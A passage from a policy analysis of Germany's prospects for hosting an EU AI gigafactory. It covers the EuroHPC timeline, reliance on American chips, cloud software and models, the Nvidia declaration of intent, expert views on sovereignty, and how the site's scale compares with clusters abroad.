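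None of the five companies that negotiated in June 2025 has publicly committed to a gigafactory. In its reply to the AfD, the government took the many expressions of interest as a sign of concrete willingness to invest. The events of 2026 suggest that the government overestimated that willingness.

### Can a German site open in 2028?

EuroHPC JU has not chosen any sites yet. On 5 November it changed the deadlines and discarded all drafts and bids in its system, so any consortium that had already submitted a bid would have had to start over. At the end of November it postponed the deadline for large sites again, from 3 to 30 December 2026, to give bidders more time. The Commission still expects to award the contracts in early 2027, with construction starting the same year.

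The ministry's AI roadmap of May 2026 gives 2028 as the date for a gigafactory to start operating. If EuroHPC JU decided by the end of March 2027 and the winner kept to the 18 months allowed, a German site would open around September 2028, about three months before the end of the target year. The schedule has already slipped by much more than three months, since in August 2025 the government expected the final decision by the end of June 2026.

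Three months is a small margin for a project of this size. If power needs scale with the number of chips, a large site with the minimum number would need around 60 megawatts for computing at the start, three times as much as Telekom's expanded Munich data centre. A consortium that already had land, permits and a grid connection could probably manage that, but one that still had to choose a location, as Hochtief did in October, would struggle.

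An opening in 2028 would cover only the first phase. The expansion depends on the next EU budget and may take up to a year, so a German gigafactory is unlikely to reach its full size before 2029, even if everything else goes to plan.

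## How far new computing capacity would reduce dependence

If a German consortium wins, Germany will get a large data centre under European control, equipped with American chips. A company that uses AI depends on the data centre's location and operator, the chips, the cloud software and the AI model. A gigafactory would reduce foreign dependence a lot for location and operator, somewhat for cloud software, and very little for chips and models.

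### Location and operator

*KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, a study for the AI think tank KIRA (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025), counts a data centre as sovereign if it is in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and a German or European organisation runs it. A gigafactory would meet both conditions, because EuroHPC JU requires the site to be in a member state and the operator to have its seat in one.

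An American-owned data centre in Germany would fail to reduce dependence, but the government wants those too. It secured new investment from Amazon at its Berlin investment summit in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026). Fox and colleagues agree that a nearby data centre has some value whoever runs it, because it attracts skilled people and responds faster, which matters for robots and self-driving cars. But they think only a European operator gives customers full control over sensitive data and lets the state check security by its own standards at any time.

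A European operator also offers some protection against political pressure. If the US government told American cloud companies to stop serving Germany, a gigafactory could keep operating. This would help only customers who had already moved there, and perhaps not all of them, because big international cloud companies may run part of a site on their own terms. A German firm could therefore end up using an American cloud inside a German gigafactory. Its data would stay in Europe, but it would still depend on the same provider.

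### Chips

Fox and colleagues exclude the origin of chips from their definition because they consider competitive chips made entirely in Europe unrealistic in the next few years. That is sensible if the aim is to decide what to build now, but it means a data centre can count as fully sovereign even if all its processors come from the United States.

A German gigafactory would look roughly like that. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, the three chipmakers that have given the Commission letters of intent, are all American. A choice of three suppliers would fit the definition of sovereignty that Bär's ministry uses, which includes less dependence on individual companies. But it would help little if the US government restricted chip exports, because US export rules apply to all three.

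Fox and colleagues cite a report that US export controls left the Chinese developer DeepSeek short of chips, so it could not offer its AI models as widely as it wanted. Similar controls on Germany are much less likely because it is a US ally, but a gigafactory would not make them any less likely.

New computing capacity would make a cut-off of American chips less damaging for a while. Chips that a German operator has already installed would keep running, and Fox and colleagues point out that chips too old to train competitive models are often still economical for running models. A German site could therefore probably keep providing everyday AI services for some years after a cut-off, though its ability to train new models would fade sooner. The danger would be greatest early on, since a large site can open with 40,000 H100 equivalents and would still need American chips for the other 60,000.

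Germany's public supercomputers also depend on American chips. JUPITER in Jülich runs on almost 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Hunter, a smaller machine in Stuttgart, uses AMD chips. Nvidia says Germany is deploying tens of thousands of its GPUs.

### Cloud software and the Munich example

A rented chip is of little use without software to load data onto it, divide up the work and turn the result into a service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell all this as one package. Fox and colleagues concede that smaller providers find the package hard to copy, and that start-ups in particular benefit from it. EuroHPC JU requires gigafactories to offer ready-made working environments, so a German site would at least give customers an alternative, though its quality would depend on the operator.

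Telekom's AI data centre in Munich is an example of what such an alternative might look like. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia presented the centre's first customers. Deutsche Telekom (2025) called the site sovereign infrastructure "Made in Germany". It meets KIRA's test for sovereignty because a German company runs it in Germany. The centre has up to 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Nvidia also supplies much of the software that makes them work, including the CUDA-X programming tools. The German software company SAP provides the platform and applications for public authorities.

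So the German software closest to the user runs on top of American software closest to the chip. Customers could probably move fairly easily from Telekom to another data centre with Nvidia chips. Moving to another make of chip would be harder, because programs written for CUDA do not run on it unchanged.

Bär, who spoke at the event, said in her statement that she was pleased about the companies' private initiative and that "the demand for AI computing power is there". She said that using AI in industry and start-ups could noticeably raise Germany's economic output and competitiveness. She named sovereignty as one of the aims of the High-Tech Agenda but did not mention the American chips and software. Digital minister Wildberger did address the partnership, saying that Germany could only develop its own skills in open exchange and "not by isolating ourselves".

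Bär's statement is the best evidence of how she sees a gigafactory in practice. She welcomes computing power in Germany even if the technology is American, which fits her view that sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. But her argument that day was about growth, and a data centre can support growth without reducing dependence.

### AI models

A gigafactory provides the machines to train and run AI models, but someone still has to develop the models. Customers could run American or Chinese models there, and many probably would. One of the first users of the Munich site was Perplexity, an American company whose chief executive said that its AI could now be "sovereign within Germany". The computing does take place in Germany, but Perplexity still controls the product.

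The German government also wants a European frontier model by 2030. Fox and colleagues estimate that Germany would need about 6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028 both to use AI throughout the economy and to develop competitive frontier models. They suggest putting around 3 million of these in one central cluster for training, 30 times the minimum for a large gigafactory at full size. The estimate is rough, and better training methods could lower it. But unless it is far too high, a single gigafactory will not be enough for a German developer to keep up with the leading American companies using the same methods.

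Smaller models need far less computing power than the largest ones. Hintze reports in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* that the publicly funded German project SOOFI presented an open language model with 30 billion parameters in August 2026. The federal government had contributed €20 million. A gigafactory would let projects like this train larger models and try out more ideas, which is probably the most realistic benefit it offers German developers.

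### The agreement with Nvidia

On 19 October 2026, Bär's ministry and the economics ministry signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for German industry. According to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026), the declaration covers "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* quotes the aim of creating "a state-of-the-art industrial AI ecosystem in Europe".

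The government also described plans for open industrial models based on Nemotron and Cosmos, two Nvidia model families. Hintze adds that Nvidia is to provide Blackwell chips, engineers and software. Nvidia, which already dominates the market for AI chips, would therefore also supply the models on which German industrial models are built.

The government has not published the terms that will determine how much this adds to Germany's dependence. If German companies can adapt the models and run them on their own computers, Nvidia cannot withdraw them later. Hintze notes that it is still unclear who will own the new models and what Nvidia has firmly promised. The public announcements gave no budget or timetable, though the partners would reportedly invest hundreds of millions of euros.

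It is unclear what Bär thinks of the Nvidia agreement. EconoTimes reports that Chancellor Merz urged companies to let AI systems use their data, but it has no comment from Bär, although her ministry was one of the two that signed. A year earlier, her ministry and its French counterpart had called technological sovereignty in AI "of vital importance" in BMFTR / MESR's *Annex 1* (2025), a plan for joint AI research. The Nvidia agreement is hard to reconcile with the ministry's aim of not deepening existing dependencies, unless the government puts similar effort into alternatives.

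### A bridge or a substitute?

Björn Ommer of LMU Munich and Patrick Glauner, two of the researchers who assessed the planned cooperation, accept that Germany needs Nvidia's chips for now. They disagree on how much computing power matters.

Ommer calls the cooperation a necessary bridge. In his view, a country that wants to shape AI independently has to run its own powerful computing infrastructure, which currently requires American chips. He argues that if Europe refused them for the sake of independence, it would lose the chance to develop its own AI systems. His conditions are that Europe controls the infrastructure's operation, data and use, and meanwhile builds up other chip suppliers and its own expertise so that the cooperation does not become "an end station".

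Glauner finds the cooperation interesting because it gives German companies quick access to powerful technology. But he warns against confusing it with technological sovereignty, for which Europe needs its own suppliers of chips, infrastructure and software. He says hundreds of millions of euros will not be enough to achieve that. He sees Germany's lack of capital, entrepreneurship and good conditions for business as a bigger problem than computing capacity, so he would cut regulation, lower energy prices and let insurers invest more in start-ups.

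If Ommer is right, a gigafactory under European control is a precondition for most other things Germany wants to do in AI. If Glauner is right, the €1 billion the federal government has set aside might do more good invested in companies. Glauner and colleagues show that neither researcher recommends racing to build ever larger language models. Glauner favours efficient models and industrial applications, and Ommer points out that frontier language models take far more resources than models for other kinds of data.

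Bär's position is closer to Ommer's than to Glauner's, since she wants computing power in Germany and accepts foreign partners, though she shares Glauner's interest in industrial applications. She has not said how Germany would eventually end its dependence on foreign partners, which Ommer treats as temporary.

### How big is a gigafactory?

An AI gigafactory would be very big by German standards. Deutsche Telekom said that the Munich site would increase AI computing power in Germany by around 50 per cent. Fox and colleagues put that site at no more than about 25,000 H100 equivalents, which would imply a national total of roughly 75,000 once it opened. A large gigafactory at full size would more than double that total.

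By international standards, it is small. The table uses figures from the KIRA study.

| Site | Status in October 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | running | 24,000 |
| Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | planned for 2026 | up to 25,000 |
| German gigafactory | planned, no date | 100,000 |
| Colossus, Memphis (xAI) | running | 275,000 |
| Cluster in South Korea | planned for 2028 | 5.1 million |
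| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | planned for 2030 | 20.3 million |

Fox and colleagues conclude that a German gigafactory would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced. That is correct if one counts chips, but it probably exaggerates the gap. The South Korean site has a planned capacity of 3 gigawatts, 20 times the 150 megawatts that a large gigafactory needs at full size. The ratio for chips is higher because the South Korean estimate is based on efficient future chips, whereas the figure of 100,000 chips for a gigafactory is only a minimum. With equally efficient chips, 150 megawatts could power about 250,000 H100 equivalents. Some of the largest announced clusters may never be built.

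The study's best-known figure, that Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, comes from a database in which the research institute Epoch AI adds up the processing speed of known AI supercomputers. The database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Fox and colleagues consider it representative, but Germany's largest existing machines belong to public research centres, which publish their specifications, while private companies often keep theirs secret, so Germany's true share could well be much lower than 2 per cent.

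The study's percentages imply a world total of about 220 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028. A full-size German gigafactory would be less than 0.05 per cent of that, too little to noticeably change Germany's position in the world. It would have to be justified by what it could do for particular users.

Fox and colleagues also estimate that Germany will need about 4.3 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028, not counting frontier models. Even their least ambitious strategy, which would meet only a fifth of this demand from German data centres, requires 850,000. All the projects known in October 2025 would bring Germany to 225,000 at most. That total appears to include the gigafactory, so without it the country would reach only about 125,000. Telekom's expansion in Munich and the Schwarz Group's plans for Dummerstorf came later and should raise these totals somewhat.

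The study's more modest proposal is a minimum of 200,000 H100 equivalents at sites that pass its sovereignty test, also by the end of 2028. A gigafactory at full size could supply half of that, but it is unlikely to be complete by then and might supply only a fifth in its first phase.

### What else Germany is building

Public supercomputers are a smaller but more certain source of computing power. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing's three centres, in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching, are all expanding. Garching, near Munich, is to get Blue Lion, a €250 million machine, in 2027. Outside estimates put its capacity at about 26,000 H100 equivalents. Stuttgart plans a successor to Hunter, Herder, for the same year, and an AI factory, HammerHAI, with a budget of €85 million.

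Blue Lion and JUPITER will together have more computing power than a large gigafactory needs when it opens, if the estimate for Blue Lion is right. Both are under public control, so they do well on location and operator. But they cannot run commercial services for large numbers of customers, and Bär's ministry wants a gigafactory to fill that gap.

Wildberger is mainly responsible for policy on private data centres. At Telekom's event with Nvidia in November 2025, he promised a draft data centre strategy by the end of that year, with better conditions for building and running them. Fox and colleagues had submitted an earlier version of their study to his ministry's consultation on the strategy. They want faster permits, cheaper and more reliable electricity, and all ministries to treat AI computing power as a priority. Most of these measures would bring more data centres to Germany without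 affecting who owns them. Wildberger said he wanted to attract foreign investment as well, so his strategy could increase both the country's computing power and the market share of American cloud companies.

### Would German companies use it?

Some critics in Germany consider a gigafactory oversized. Fox and colleagues reply that the risk of building too much is low even if Germany expands much faster than planned. Bär agrees, saying the demand is there, and Telekom's sold-out data centre supports their view.

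The KIRA study estimates that Germany would need 4.3 million H100 equivalents to use AI widely, but companies can rent much of that capacity abroad. Many have good reason to, since the American clouds are convenient and their software is hard to replace. A German gigafactory could therefore struggle to find customers even if German demand were 40 times its capacity. Telekom's managers fear much the same thing when they ask who would use the site.

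Higher costs would make this worse. Fox and colleagues mention an outside estimate of €6–8 billion for one gigafactory, well above the official figures. At €8 billion, the maximum of €1 billion each from the EU and the German government would cover a quarter of the cost, and the operator would have to earn back the rest from customers.

The big cloud companies, most of them American, are the customers best able to rent thousands of chips at once. Their business might well save a German gigafactory financially, but the chips rented to American cloud companies would not be available to the German firms that Bär's ministry wants to give an alternative.
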